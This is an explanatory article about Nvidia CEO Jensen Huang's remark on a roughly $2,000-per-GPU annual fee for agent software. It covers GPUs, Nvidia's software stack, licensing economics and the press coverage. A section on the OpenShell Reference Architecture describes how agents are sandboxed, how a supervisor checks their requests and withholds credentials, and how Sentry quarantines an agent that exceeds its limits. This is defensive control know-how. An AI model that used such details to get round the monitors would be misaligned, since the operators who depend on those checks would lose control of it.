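# Nvidia's proposed fee of $2,000 per GPU per year for software that runs AI agents

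## How Nvidia sells chips and software

Nvidia, an American company based in Santa Clara, California, designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. GPUs bring in most of its revenue, largely through sales of complete systems for data centers. Nvidia also writes software for its GPUs, some of which it gives away and some of which it licenses for a yearly fee. On 22 October 2026, in a question-and-answer session at the company's GTC Berlin conference, chief executive Jensen Huang put the price of its software for running AI agents at about $2,000 per GPU per year. The figure caused confusion because Nvidia already charged more than twice as much for a suite called Nvidia AI Enterprise and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia discusses $2,000-per-GPU annual fee for software*, had not made clear whether that suite overlapped with the agent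 software.

### GPUs, AI factories and agents

A CPU, the ordinary processor in a computer, runs each sequence of operations as fast as it can and handles a few tens of them at once, while a GPU handles thousands. Each sequence runs more slowly on a GPU, but the GPU does much more total work per second for a similar price and power draw, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming explains. This design suited 3D graphics, which require a computer to calculate the colors of many pixels at once. It also suits neural networks, because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplications that can be done at the same time.

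Data center GPUs do two main jobs for AI, training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers from large amounts of data. Inference is using the finished model to answer a request. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and each token takes another pass through the model. The largest models need many GPUs at once, so Nvidia sells whole racks as well as chips. One of its Blackwell-generation systems links 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and operators can join hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively a single machine, according to Nvidia's annual report (2026). Huang wrote in the same report that inference had overtaken training as the dominant kind of work.

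"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to do this work. Nvidia's *What Is an AI Factory?* contrasts it with a general-purpose data center and describes its main product as intelligence, measured in tokens. It uses familiar parts (processors, networking, storage, cooling and software), but the name implies a different economic role. Huang told reporters in March 2026 that older computers mostly retrieved stored information, while the new ones manufacture tokens. *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026* (Noles, 2026) treats that statement as the core of Nvidia's pitch. On this view, a GPU is production machinery, and its owner can compare any yearly charge on it with the value of what it produces.

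Huang gave rough numbers for the idea in Berlin, the day before the remark about licensing. He said a factory drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $50 billion and should bring in roughly $40 billion a year, so a delay of one quarter loses about $10 billion, Kerravala (2026) reported in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*. The income figures are a seller's estimates of its customers' revenue. Profit would be lower, because the owner still has to pay for electricity, staff and eventually new chips.

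An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data with little human intervention. If an accounts department receives a supplier's invoice for 500 chairs, a chatbot could summarize it, while an agent could look up the purchase order, find that the company ordered only 450, check the warehouse's delivery record, hold the payment and ask the supplier for a corrected bill. A model has to run inference again to choose each step, so handling one invoice can use many times as many tokens as answering one question. The lookups mostly need CPUs, which is one reason Nvidia now sells its own CPU, Vera, alongside its GPUs.

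Companies want to supervise agents because of what the agents can do. To handle the invoice, an agent must be able to read confidential accounts, run code and send messages outside the company. Nvidia sees a market for controls on agents with these abilities. In a March 2026 keynote, Huang listed all three and said that no company could allow the combination without controls (Nvidia, 2026).

### The software between a GPU and an agent

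Several layers of software lie between the GPU and the agent that checks the invoice. The lowest layer is the driver, the program that lets a computer's operating system use the GPU. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains that every use of the GPU depends on the driver, even displaying a picture on a screen.

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 so that programmers could use a GPU for any kind of computation without going through the interfaces meant for graphics. Developers download the CUDA Toolkit separately from the driver. It includes a compiler, which turns written code into instructions for the chip, and a runtime library for routine tasks such as allocating memory and copying data between processors. CUDA works on every Nvidia GPU, but programs written for it do not ordinarily run on a competitor's chips without some translation, which gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia.

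Few people who build AI products write CUDA code themselves. They use libraries, collections of ready-made routines that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of its chips. For example, cuDNN handles the standard operations of neural networks, and cuDF handles large tables of business data. Researchers define and train models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call on libraries like these. In the March keynote, Huang called the libraries the company's "crown jewels."

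Serving software loads a model onto GPUs, takes in requests and divides the work among the processors. Nvidia's serving products include TensorRT-LLM, which speeds up language models, and Dynamo, which can use different processors to read a request and write the answer. NIM packages a model with its serving software so that a company can run it as a ready-made service.

Much of an AI factory's revenue depends on this layer. The factory's power supply is fixed, so its owner can sell more only by getting more tokens from the same electricity. In March, Huang showed a case in which companies that sell inference went from an average of about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 on the same hardware after Nvidia updated their software. Nvidia chose this example, and other customers may gain much less, but even a tenth of that gain would be worth paying for.

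The top layer is the software that runs and supervises agents. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and keeps track of what has happened so far. It also limits which files, networks and tools the agent can reach. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source sandbox for agents, belongs to this layer.

Other programs run alongside the stack and manage the machines, for example by scheduling jobs or splitting one GPU among several users. In its documentation, Nvidia groups the drivers with these programs and puts nearly everything else under application development, so its diagram has two layers rather than the five described above.

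The agent in the accounts department uses all of this software, from the driver up. "The software that runs agents" can therefore mean only the top layer or the whole stack, and a customer paying $2,000 would get very different products in the two cases.

### What is free and what needs a licence

Nvidia does not charge extra for much of its software. In its annual report, it distinguishes software that is an integral part of its data center products from software it sells licences for, chiefly AI Enterprise and a product for virtual desktops. Developers can also download many of the libraries and tools without buying anything.

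Software can be free of charge without being open source. Open-source software comes with source code that others may read, change and reuse. NIM's code is closed, but members of Nvidia's developer program can download the software and build prototypes for free. They need a licence to put the result into production, meaning real use by staff or customers. Nvidia's *Platform Overview* describes the same arrangement for the rest of the suite, with free experiments first and a subscription once the business depends on the software.

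The fact that OpenShell is open source does not rule out a fee for a package that includes it. AI Enterprise contains open-source programs that anyone can get elsewhere. For those programs, subscribers pay for security patches, technical support with agreed response times, and versions that Nvidia promises not to change in ways that break the customer's own programs. A bank may value these services highly, while a large cloud company with hundreds of its own engineers may not need them at all.

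Nvidia has had good reasons to give software away. In March, Huang described the strategy as a flywheel in which a large number of installed GPUs attracts developers, who create new uses, which sell more GPUs. By his account, Nvidia started the flywheel by putting CUDA on its gaming cards, and so into ordinary people's computers, which at first consumed most of its profits. Free updates also kept old chips useful, and Huang pointed out that the price of renting Ampere GPUs, then about six years old, was rising. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and hardware sales have to cover their salaries wherever that software is free.

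A separate fee would recover some of the cost of the software. It could also reduce chip sales if it pushed developers toward other chips, which is presumably why Nvidia has tended to charge businesses that use its software in production but not people who are still experimenting.

### A one-off sale and a yearly licence

When Nvidia sells a GPU, it earns the price once, and it earns more from that customer only if the customer expands or replaces its machines. A yearly software licence brings in recurring revenue, meaning income that continues each year for as long as the customer renews.

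Suppose a hypothetical chip maker sells 1,000 GPUs every year at $20,000 each, and every buyer also takes a software licence at $1,000 per GPU per year. Hardware brings in $20 million every year. Licences bring in $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $5 million by the fifth, because earlier buyers keep paying. If chip sales then stopped, hardware revenue would drop to zero in the sixth year, while the licences would still bring in $5 million.

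Recurring income appeals to sellers largely because it grows even when sales of new chips do not, and it offsets some of the lost revenue when customers pause their building plans. It is also easier to forecast. Apart from support, an additional licence costs the seller little to supply because the software is already written. For these reasons, investors often value a dollar of recurring income more than a dollar from a one-time sale.

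Licence revenue depends heavily on renewals, however. If only 80% of the invented company's licences were renewed each year, they would bring in about $3.4 million in the fifth year instead of $5 million. Licence revenue would never exceed $5 million a year, because at 5,000 licences, the 1,000 that lapsed each year would cancel out the 1,000 new ones. Customers who retire old GPUs reduce revenue in the same way as those who decline to renew. Even if every licence were renewed, licences would bring in $15 million over the first five years, compared with $100 million from hardware.

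The seller also has to choose which unit to charge for. Office software companies usually charge per user. Companies that offer AI models over the internet commonly charge by the token, which comes close to charging by the task. In its licence agreement, Nvidia (2024) allowed for subscriptions per GPU, per CPU socket and per node (a single server), as well as subscriptions based on usage and licences with no end date. Nvidia (2025) kept the subscription per GPU in the following year's version.

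A per-GPU licence costs the same however much the customer uses the GPU. Suppose one of the invented company's customers pays $100,000 a year to license 100 GPUs. If its agents check 10,000 invoices that year, the licence costs $10 per invoice. If they check ten million, it costs one cent per invoice. The cost per invoice falls as the customer uses its GPUs more, but a customer whose GPUs are idle half the time still pays the full fee.

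For a company selling software for agents, charging per GPU has a clear advantage over charging per user. If an agent takes over part of a clerk's work, the customer may need fewer clerks, and a per-user fee would then bring in less just as the software became more useful. Revenue from a per-GPU fee would tend to rise, since more agents need more computing. But that revenue can fall when chips improve. If next year's GPU does twice the work of this year's, the customer can run the same agents with half the licences, and the seller has to raise the price or hope that demand grows enough to make up the lost revenue.

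A price per GPU per year also does not by itself determine who needs to buy the licence. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and Huang said in March that about 60% of its business came from the five largest cloud and internet companies. Those companies use some of their GPUs for internal work and rent others to outside customers. An accounts department may therefore run its agent on a GPU that it rents by the hour from a company that bought the hardware from somebody else.

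## What Huang said in Berlin and how it was reported

Huang opened GTC Berlin on Wednesday, 21 October 2026, with a keynote to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at the Tempodrom auditorium. McHugh (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, that Huang spent much of the speech urging Europe to build more data centers and promoted a modular one that arrives in a box like a shipping container. He also presented OpenShell and Sentry as ways to keep agents from breaking company policy. A protest briefly interrupted the speech. Liang (2026) attributed it to Greenpeace in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*.

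McHugh mentioned no price for the software. In *Nvidia's Berlin GTC*, Patrizio (2026) summed up the conference in a headline about faster AI factories, lower power use and more secure agents. The keynote would have been the obvious place for Nvidia to launch a new licence in Berlin.

Huang gave the $2,000 figure the next day, in a question-and-answer session. An executive answering questions has to improvise, so the figure is weaker evidence of a settled price than a prepared slide or press release would be. Huang also discussed OpenShell in the session. Asked about AI safety, he said, "If you're making an omelette, you don't need a hammer," presumably meaning that an agent should get only the tools its task requires. OpenShell was therefore probably among the products he meant when he talked about software for agents.

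### The wording of the remark

Tom's Hardware took the remark from a video of the session, and the hardware site Notebookcheck reprinted it the same day in Sozinov's article *Nvidia discusses $2,000-per-GPU annual fee for running AI agents*. In this transcription, Huang first predicted that software licensing "will become increasingly a major part of our company's business." He started to explain how ("The way that we license will be") but broke off, said "for example," and gave a price of "about $2,000 per GPU per year." The fee would let a customer run "all the software that Nvidia provides that runs agents on these AI factories."

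The forecast covers licensing in general, including the licences Nvidia already sells. "Increasingly" suggests growth from an existing base, and Huang didn't give a date or say what share of revenue would count as "major." The forecast could come true if Nvidia sold more of its existing suite, even if it never introduced a separate licence for agent software.

Most of the uncertainty about whether Nvidia already charged the fee comes from Huang's broken-off sentence. It begins in the future tense, with how Nvidia "will" license the software, and resumes in the present, with "it's about $2,000." Huang may have been quoting an existing price, or he may equally have been describing a future arrangement in the present tense, as people often do when explaining a plan aloud.

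It is also unclear whether Huang was illustrating the practice of charging per GPU per year, in which case $2,000 could have been a convenient round number, or giving one of several prices that vary by product or customer. Either way, "for example" makes it hard to treat $2,000 as the single price of Nvidia's agent software.

The word "about" makes the figure even less precise. Nvidia's list price for AI Enterprise is exactly $4,500, and an executive quoting from a price list could give the exact number. Rounding is the most ordinary explanation, but "about" could also describe an average across contracts with different discounts, or an estimate of a price Nvidia had not yet set.

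Huang's description leaves it unclear which software the fee would cover. "All the software that Nvidia provides" sounds like a single fee for everything, including programs that Nvidia gives away. "That runs agents" could limit the fee to the top layer of the stack, or it could exclude almost nothing. Taken literally, the phrase also covers OpenShell, which is free, so Huang was either thinking of a paid package that includes it or speaking loosely.

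Neither Sozinov nor TechSpot's *Nvidia's AI chips already make billions* gives the question Huang was answering. Knowing it would help readers judge whether the $2,000 was a forecast for an investor asking where growth will come from or a price for a customer asking what the software costs.

### A current price, an example or a plan

Reporters understood the remark as the current cost of a licence, an example of how Nvidia would price licensing, or a plan for a new fee. One TechSpot article used all three interpretations. Its opening paragraph reports Huang as saying that the software costs about $2,000 per GPU every year to run, its second calls the figure "his example," and its headline says he wants the money.

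Tom's Hardware seemed to describe a current price, writing that Huang had put the annual cost of licensing at around $2,000 per GPU. But it wrote in its subheading that Huang had yet to reveal when the pricing could take effect, which suggests that customers were not yet paying it.

Other outlets described the fee as a plan but differed on how firm it was. Sozinov wrote that Nvidia "is considering" it. In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) wrote in *黃仁勳預告輝達 AI 軟體新收費模式* ("Jensen Huang previews a new way of charging for Nvidia's AI software") that Nvidia may charge this way in the future. The Hungarian site PCWPlus.hu wrote in *Az Nvidia nagyon drágán eladja a chipeket* ("Nvidia sells its chips at very high prices") that Huang would like to charge the fee. Another Hungarian site, HardverFokusz.hu, went furthest with its headline, *Az Nvidia új licencdíjat vezet be az AI-ágensekre* (2026; "Nvidia introduces new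 licence fee for AI agents"), though the article itself says only that Huang announced that the company plans one.

The transcript supports some of these versions better than others. "Is considering" implies that Nvidia was still debating the fee, and "announced" implies that it had made a decision and chosen to make it public. Huang's remark is evidence of neither. Reading the remark as a plan requires assuming that the "will" in his unfinished sentence also applies to the $2,000, which is possible but means finishing the sentence for him.

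Huang's use of the present tense, "it's," supports reading the figure as a current price, and that reading also explains why he gave no launch date. The list prices that reporters compared with the figure weaken this reading because they were all much higher, even the discounted price for a five-year commitment.

The transcript best supports reading the $2,000 as an example, because Huang used that word. This reading also leaves the most uncertain, since the example could be of a current price or a planned one. Only evidence from outside the remark could show which. If $2,000 was a current price in October, some customers should have received quotes or invoices for around that amount. If it was planned, Nvidia should eventually release a new product or add a line to its price list.

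HardverFokusz.hu also concluded that the new pricing was a large reduction from the $4,500 charged for AI Enterprise. That conclusion holds only if both prices are for the same software on the same terms, and Huang did not say they are.

### How the story spread

The Register, a British technology news site, was the first to report the remark, according to TechSpot. Its story is dated the day of the session. Several other outlets picked up the story three or four days later, starting with Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck on Sunday, 25 October. Le Comptoir du Hardware's French article *NVIDIA veut monétiser l'IA à tous les étages* (2026), or "Nvidia wants to monetize AI at every level", was among those published on Monday.

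| Published | Outlet or author | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | The Register | First report of the remark |
| 25 October | Tom's Hardware | Wording taken from a video; a revenue scenario from the site FourWeekMBA |
| 25 October | Sozinov | A list of what Huang left open; a warning that the revenue figures were illustrative |
| 25 October | HardverFokusz.hu | The claim that the fee amounts to a price cut |
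| 26 October, Taiwan time | 葉 | Three possibilities for what the fee covers |
| 26 October | TechSpot | Credit to The Register; the question of how Nvidia counts a GPU |
| 26 October | Le Comptoir du Hardware | A headline that places the news in a wider push for revenue |
| 26 October | PCWPlus.hu | Conversion of the fee into 656,000 forints |

All of the articles go back to one short answer from Huang, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sozinov named Tom's Hardware as the source, and 葉 compiled the Taiwanese report from foreign coverage. The most direct records of the answer are the video and The Register's report.

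The wording of the forecast about licensing is better attested than the wording of the sentence with the price. TechSpot, which credited The Register with the quotation, printed the forecast in the same words as Tom's Hardware, a modest sign that the transcription is right. But TechSpot paraphrased the sentence with the price, so the exact wording of that sentence, including the break and "for example," depends on the version that Tom's Hardware published and Sozinov repeated.

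The reports differed from Huang's remarks most in their degree of certainty. Huang hesitates in the transcript, but the headlines left this out. In them, Nvidia "discusses" the figure, Huang "wants" it or the company "introduces" it. A reader who saw only "introduces" would reasonably expect to find a product on sale.

Some later articles were more careful than their headlines. Sozinov pointed out that calculations based on five million licences were not a forecast by Nvidia. 葉 separated three possibilities that other reports had conflated: the $2,000 might pay for AI Enterprise itself, a different suite, or a service that Nvidia had not yet announced. Neither they nor TechSpot quoted an Nvidia spokesperson, so the uncertainty remained unresolved.

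### What Huang left unsaid

Sozinov listed four gaps: which products the fee would cover, when it would take effect, how many GPUs would be eligible, and whether $2,000 was the standard or final price.

The list of products matters most, because without it nobody can judge whether the fee is high or low. It would also show whether customers who already subscribe to AI Enterprise would pay the $2,000 on top of their subscription, in place of it, or not at all.

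Without a start date, it is unclear whether the fee would apply to GPUs that customers already own. A company that bought its chips in 2025 budgeted for them without this charge. Nvidia could exempt such a company, bill it from the launch date, or wait until its existing contracts expire, and the choice would affect how quickly the fee brings in revenue.

The bill could vary greatly depending on which GPUs need a licence. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs in one data center and uses 200 to run agents and the rest to train models. At Huang's figure, licensing the whole site would cost $2 million a year, while licensing only the GPUs running agents would cost $400,000. Huang's phrase "on these AI factories" suggests data centers rather than desktop machines, but it leaves unclear whether the fee would apply to every GPU in a data center or only to those running agents. Many companies move GPUs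 between jobs during the day, so a licence limited to agents would need a rule for counting the GPUs that run them.

Large buyers of business software rarely pay the list price. The biggest customers would probably pay less than $2,000 if that was the starting point for negotiation, while small customers would probably pay more if it was already an average after discounts. Huang also did not say whether the fee included technical support, as the $4,500 price of AI Enterprise does.

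### Nvidia's statements since October

Nvidia appears to have made no further public statement about the fee by early December 2026. It had several occasions to explain the remark, although its leadership was in turmoil for much of that time. Huang resigned in mid-November after a scandal over his private life, and chief financial officer Colette Kress became interim chief executive.

Kress led the quarterly results call on 17 November. In the statement published with the results, Kress mentioned the launch of Vera Rubin and said the product roadmap was on track, but did not mention software licensing. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Kress raised the revenue growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to 75% and told analysts that it was "business as usual." Investors worried mainly that Nvidia might withdraw that forecast after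 losing its founder, and a possible software fee concerned them much less. An analyst may still have asked about licensing on the call without the press reporting the answer.

On the same call, the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back as chief executive, but it reinstated him six days later. Nvidia's announcement covered Huang's candor, national security and compliance, and did not mention prices or products. The reinstatement put Huang, who had named the figure for the fee, back in a position to act on it.

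An explanation was more likely at two events on 1 December, both covered by 郑 (2026) in *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%* ("Jensen Huang misses GTC during closed-door questioning; Nvidia closes up 2.7%"). At a UBS investor conference, Kress repeated the growth forecast and said demand still exceeded supply. At GTC Washington, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck gave the keynote in Huang's absence. The software news there included new open models, a library for fusion research and a set of tests, developed with Microsoft, for model risks. 郑 described these in some detail but mentioned no licence for agent software.

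Huang made an unscheduled appearance at the Washington conference the next morning. In *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*, Betz (2026) reported that Huang promoted new AI infrastructure there, hours after answering questions behind closed doors in Congress.

Nvidia announced no product in the six weeks after Huang spoke, which is some evidence that it was not about to introduce a new fee. The evidence is weaker than it would be in an ordinary autumn, because the company changed its chief executive twice in that time. If $2,000 was already a typical price, Nvidia would have had nothing new to announce, so the silence is not evidence against that possibility.

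## What Nvidia's agent software does

Huang named no products when he gave the $2,000 figure. The day before, Nvidia had launched the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a design for running agents. It fits the phrase "runs agents on these AI factories" better than most of what the company announced in Berlin. Huang may have meant other software too, because an agent also needs a model, and Nvidia has separate software for building and serving models.

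### The OpenShell Reference Architecture

A reference architecture is a published design that server makers and customers can build from instead of working out for themselves which parts to combine. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) lists four main parts of Nvidia's design. Vera Rubin systems run the models. Vera CPUs run the agent harness, the program that connects the model to the agent's tools. OpenShell confines the agent, and Sentry monitors it from BlueField networking chips.

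All three names in that sentence refer to hardware, which customers buy in the ordinary way. The software in the design consists of OpenShell, Sentry and whatever programs serve the model. If Huang had this design in mind, the fee would cover some or all of that software.

A few weeks earlier, on 28 September, Nvidia (2026) presented a forerunner called the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell and Sentry with BlueField-4, according to Nvidia's product page for OpenShell. The Berlin version appears to add the processors that run the agents and the models. "Open" means that other companies may build from the design, not necessarily that every program in it is open source.

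Pogorelec (2026) reported in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* that the architecture was available at launch, though some of its parts may not have been. When Nvidia introduced BlueField-4, it expected early availability in 2026 as part of Vera Rubin systems, and it planned for server makers and cloud companies to offer Vera CPUs from the fall, so few customers can have had the whole system running when Huang spoke. The two banks that Pogorelec named, BBVA and Santander, were still exploring it.

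### One task, step by step

Before the accounts department's agent starts work on the invoice for 500 chairs, an administrator writes a policy, a text file listing the files, networks and tools the agent may use. OpenShell denies any access the policy does not grant. This agent's policy might let it read purchase orders and delivery records, put a payment on hold and write to the supplier.

Policies can grant more access than intended, especially when they refer to outside services with their own permissions. OpenShell therefore includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check a policy against the maximum permissions the organization allows. Suppose the company forbids all agents to change suppliers' bank details, but a draft policy gives this agent broad access to the payment system. The prover can detect that the draft would allow this change, so a reviewer can correct the policy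 before anyone uses it.

The gateway, OpenShell's management program, then starts a sandbox on a Vera CPU and puts the agent inside. Nvidia enforces the sandbox's limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or a network connection. The limits also apply to any code the agent writes and any programs it launches. A large company might run thousands of sandboxes, and the gateway lets it manage them in groups, with separate permissions for each team.

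In its technical post on the architecture, Nvidia (2026) summarized measurements by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware. On Vera, sandboxes started more than three times as fast as on a leading conventional CPU, and agents completed their work cycles 1.8 times as fast. One rack could hold more than 11,000 agent environments at once. CoreWeave has an interest in favorable results because it plans to offer Vera to its customers. The figures support the case for buying a CPU and have little to do with a software licence.

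To choose its first step, the agent sends the invoice and its instructions to the model, which runs on GPUs. The model's output might be an instruction to look up the purchase order. The harness turns that output into a request, which has to leave the sandbox to reach the company's purchasing system.

A supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests. It is a separate program that runs outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot rewrite the supervisor's rules. For common kinds of web traffic that an administrator has configured, the supervisor can allow reads and block writes, even through the same interface. With such a rule, the accounts agent could look up the order for 450 chairs but not change it to 500.

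The supervisor also handles credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Nvidia keeps the real ones out of the sandbox, so the agent never has them. When the agent's request to the purchasing system, for example, has passed its checks, the supervisor inserts the real credential and sends the request on.

These checks all run as software on the agent's server and depend on that server being secure. Sentry adds a layer on separate hardware, BlueField-4. This is a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main processor. In the reference design, BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, so every request from the agent to the model passes through it, according to Nvidia's (2026) post on Sentry.

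Sentry gets its information mainly from two components. A gateway called DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic and tests each request against the customer's rules. The other component, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory to identify which programs are running. Together they let Sentry check whether a request is allowed and whether it came from software the customer has approved. Specialized AI models can also classify the agent's messages to detect a gradual departure from its task.

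Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to exceed its limits. BlueField-4 keeps a record of the agent's activity that investigators can use afterwards, and the record is designed to reveal any tampering. Gibson also reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry raises the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%, presumably because it moves security work off the CPU. Both figures come from the seller, and customers could see a much smaller increase than 20%.

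An agent can still make mistakes within the limits set on its access. OpenShell could stop the accounts agent from paying the supplier, but if the policy lets it put payments on hold, the agent can hold the wrong one. A company paying a fee for these products would still bear the cost of checking the agent's work.

### Which parts are optional

Customers do not have to use Nvidia's models or adopt the whole design. They can choose their own models and harnesses, open or closed, and Gibson lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies whose agents can run on it. The analyst firm Futurum pointed out in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex run in OpenShell without modification.

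OpenShell doesn't require Vera either. It was in early preview before Vera systems were due on sale, and Nvidia planned then to support Ubuntu, Windows and Red Hat's OpenShift. OpenShell also runs on small machines. Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, included it in the software for Nvidia's laptops and desktop systems, and said it was coming to desktop agents from Perplexity and ServiceNow.

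Sentry, by contrast, needs BlueField-4. OpenShell works without Sentry, which Nvidia described as an additional safeguard alongside the software boundary. A company with older servers could run its agents in OpenShell without this hardware layer, or buy monitoring from a security firm. Nvidia named CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms running their own security models for agents on another Nvidia product, the Groq 3 LPX.

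A price per GPU is an odd fit for OpenShell, which runs on a CPU, and Sentry, which runs on a DPU. OpenShell doesn't need a GPU on site. If the accounts agent runs on the company's own server and calls a model that Anthropic or OpenAI hosts, the GPUs belong to somebody else. Nvidia could still count GPUs as a rough measure of a data center's size, but the unit Huang chose better suits the software that serves models, or a bundle in which that software is the main item.

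### Whether OpenShell is free

Nvidia publishes OpenShell's source code, and Unimon's *What is NVIDIA OpenShell?* gives its licence as Apache 2.0. This common open-source licence lets other companies put the code in products they sell. Nvidia cannot withdraw that permission for versions it has already released.

On 10 November, after the Berlin conference, Nvidia announced that it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software for data centers. Barkley (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organizations building OpenShell into their products would govern it. The foundation accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, a label it uses for early-stage projects and that is unrelated to the sandboxes that hold agents.

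On 1 December, Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano said at GTC Washington that the company was licensing OpenShell to the industry free of charge (杨, 2026, *英伟达推出OpenShell，并免费开放给行业*, "Nvidia launches OpenShell and opens it to the industry free of charge"). He compared it to the three-point seat belt, presumably because Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on that design. Boitano's statement is the best evidence that Huang's fee, whatever it covers, is not a charge for permission to use OpenShell, because Boitano is responsible for enterprise computing and was giving a prepared talk nearly six weeks after Huang's remark.

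Nvidia can gain from OpenShell without charging for it. Futurum argued that if companies adopt it as the standard place to run agents, Nvidia will set the limits within which competitors' models operate. The donation weakens that argument somewhat, because other companies will now share decisions about the code. Nvidia would still benefit if OpenShell worked best with Vera and BlueField-4, which only Nvidia designs. Adoption has started well. Nvidia's press release listed Databricks, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among the users, though the list doesn't show how much any of them uses OpenShell.

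Sentry's terms are less clear. Nvidia built it on DOCA, its software platform for BlueField and other networking chips. The licence in Nvidia's *DOCA SDK Documentation* is proprietary. Customers may not distribute DOCA as a standalone product without a separate agreement, or use it in ways that would bring it under an open-source licence. Sentry as a whole is therefore probably not open source, although some of the underlying code is, including Envoy, which Nvidia used as the basis for DOCA Tower. Nvidia does not appear to have published a separate price for Sentry, so it may come with the hardware, with a paid subscription or under terms negotiated with each customer.

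### Software for models and for building agents

Dynamo divides the work of serving a model among many GPUs. It is especially useful for agents because they send the model much the same history at every step. Suppose the accounts agent makes 20 requests that all begin with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. If the GPUs started afresh each time, they would process 200,000 tokens of repeated text. Dynamo can send each request to a GPU that still holds the results from the previous one, so the GPUs process those 10,000 tokens only once. Nvidia released Dynamo in March 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence and planned to support it through AI Enterprise as well. At the time, Huang called it the operating system of an AI factory, which resembles the wording in Berlin. This is weak evidence, since Nvidia later used nearly the same phrase when it launched BlueField-4.

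Nvidia introduced NIM, its packaged models, in March 2024. Each package includes versions tuned for different GPUs and gives programs a standard way to send requests, so a company can switch models without rewriting its agent. The model itself is often free to download, so customers who license NIM for production pay for the packaging, tuning and support. NIM has the clearest link to an existing fee of all the products here, because Nvidia can already price that licence per GPU.

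NeMo is a family of tools for building models and agents. Developers use it to prepare training data, adapt a model to a company's work, test the result and connect agents to tools. Nvidia has released several parts as open source, including the NeMo framework for training, a toolkit for building agents and Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs. In April 2025 it also released a set of packaged NeMo services for businesses, and using these in production requires an AI Enterprise licence. Much of NeMo is used before an agent is deployed, so it fits "runs agents" less well than Dynamo or NIM.

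Nemotron is Nvidia's family of models. Nvidia publishes their weights, the numbers that training produces, so that customers can run and adapt the models on their own machines. On 1 December, Delgado announced two new ones, Nemotron 4 Super and Nemotron 3.5 Decision, and described both as open. Open models do not always have standard open-source licences, and Nvidia has released earlier Nemotron models under its own terms, which allow commercial use. A customer with the weights does not need to pay Nvidia for each token, but does need hardware to run the model, usually an Nvidia GPU.

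NemoClaw is a ready-made installation of OpenShell and Nemotron models for assistants that run all the time, such as one that watches an inbox and acts when a message arrives. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* describes it as a reference stack, a working example for others to build on. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Enables Policy-Based Security for Evolving Autonomous Systems* calls it open source and says it was in early preview alongside OpenShell. Neither description suggests a product that a large company would license for thousands of GPUs.

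Nvidia calls some of this software the Agent Toolkit. It listed Nemotron, OpenShell and NemoClaw as parts of the toolkit when it announced that the toolkit would be available with Private Cloud AI, a system from the server maker HPE. In Berlin it added an Agent Knowledge Foundation and Kumo, a family of models for structured data, according to Kerravala. Huang may have meant the toolkit when he said "all the software," and Nvidia is still adding to it. But the parts Nvidia has described most fully are free, so a paid version would have to include something more.

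### What a fee could pay for

The terms in the table apply to the code or the model itself, not to support.

| Component | Function | Open source or paid | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Limits what an agent can reach | Open source | A supported computer; no local GPU if the model runs elsewhere |
| OpenShell Reference Architecture | Design for running and monitoring agents | Published design; customers pay for the hardware | Vera Rubin, Vera and BlueField-4 for the full version |
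| Sentry | Monitors agents from outside and quarantines them | Probably not open source; price unclear | BlueField-4 |
| Dynamo | Divides model serving among GPUs | Open source | GPUs, usually across several servers |
| NIM | Packages a model with its serving software | Free for prototypes, paid in production | Nvidia GPUs |
| NeMo | Builds, adapts and tests models and agents | Some parts open source, some paid in production | GPUs for training; CPUs are enough for some tools |
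| Nemotron | Models that agents can use | Open models | Usually a GPU; larger models need several |
| NemoClaw | Installs an always-on agent | Open source, according to Quantum Zeitgeist | A supported computer, plus a local or remote model |

Nvidia documents what these products do and, for most of them, whether the code is free. It has not documented a package that includes them all for $2,000 per GPU per year. If such a package exists or is planned, customers would be paying mainly for something other than the free code in it.

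The fee may cover the same security fixes and support that AI Enterprise subscribers already get. The fixes would be especially important for OpenShell, because it controls an agent's access to a company's confidential accounts.

Nvidia could also charge for certified builds, which are sets of software versions it has tested together. The driver, Dynamo, the model and OpenShell change on their own schedules, and an update to one can break another. A customer with a few servers can wait to see which versions work together, but one running thousands of agents may prefer to pay Nvidia to test them.

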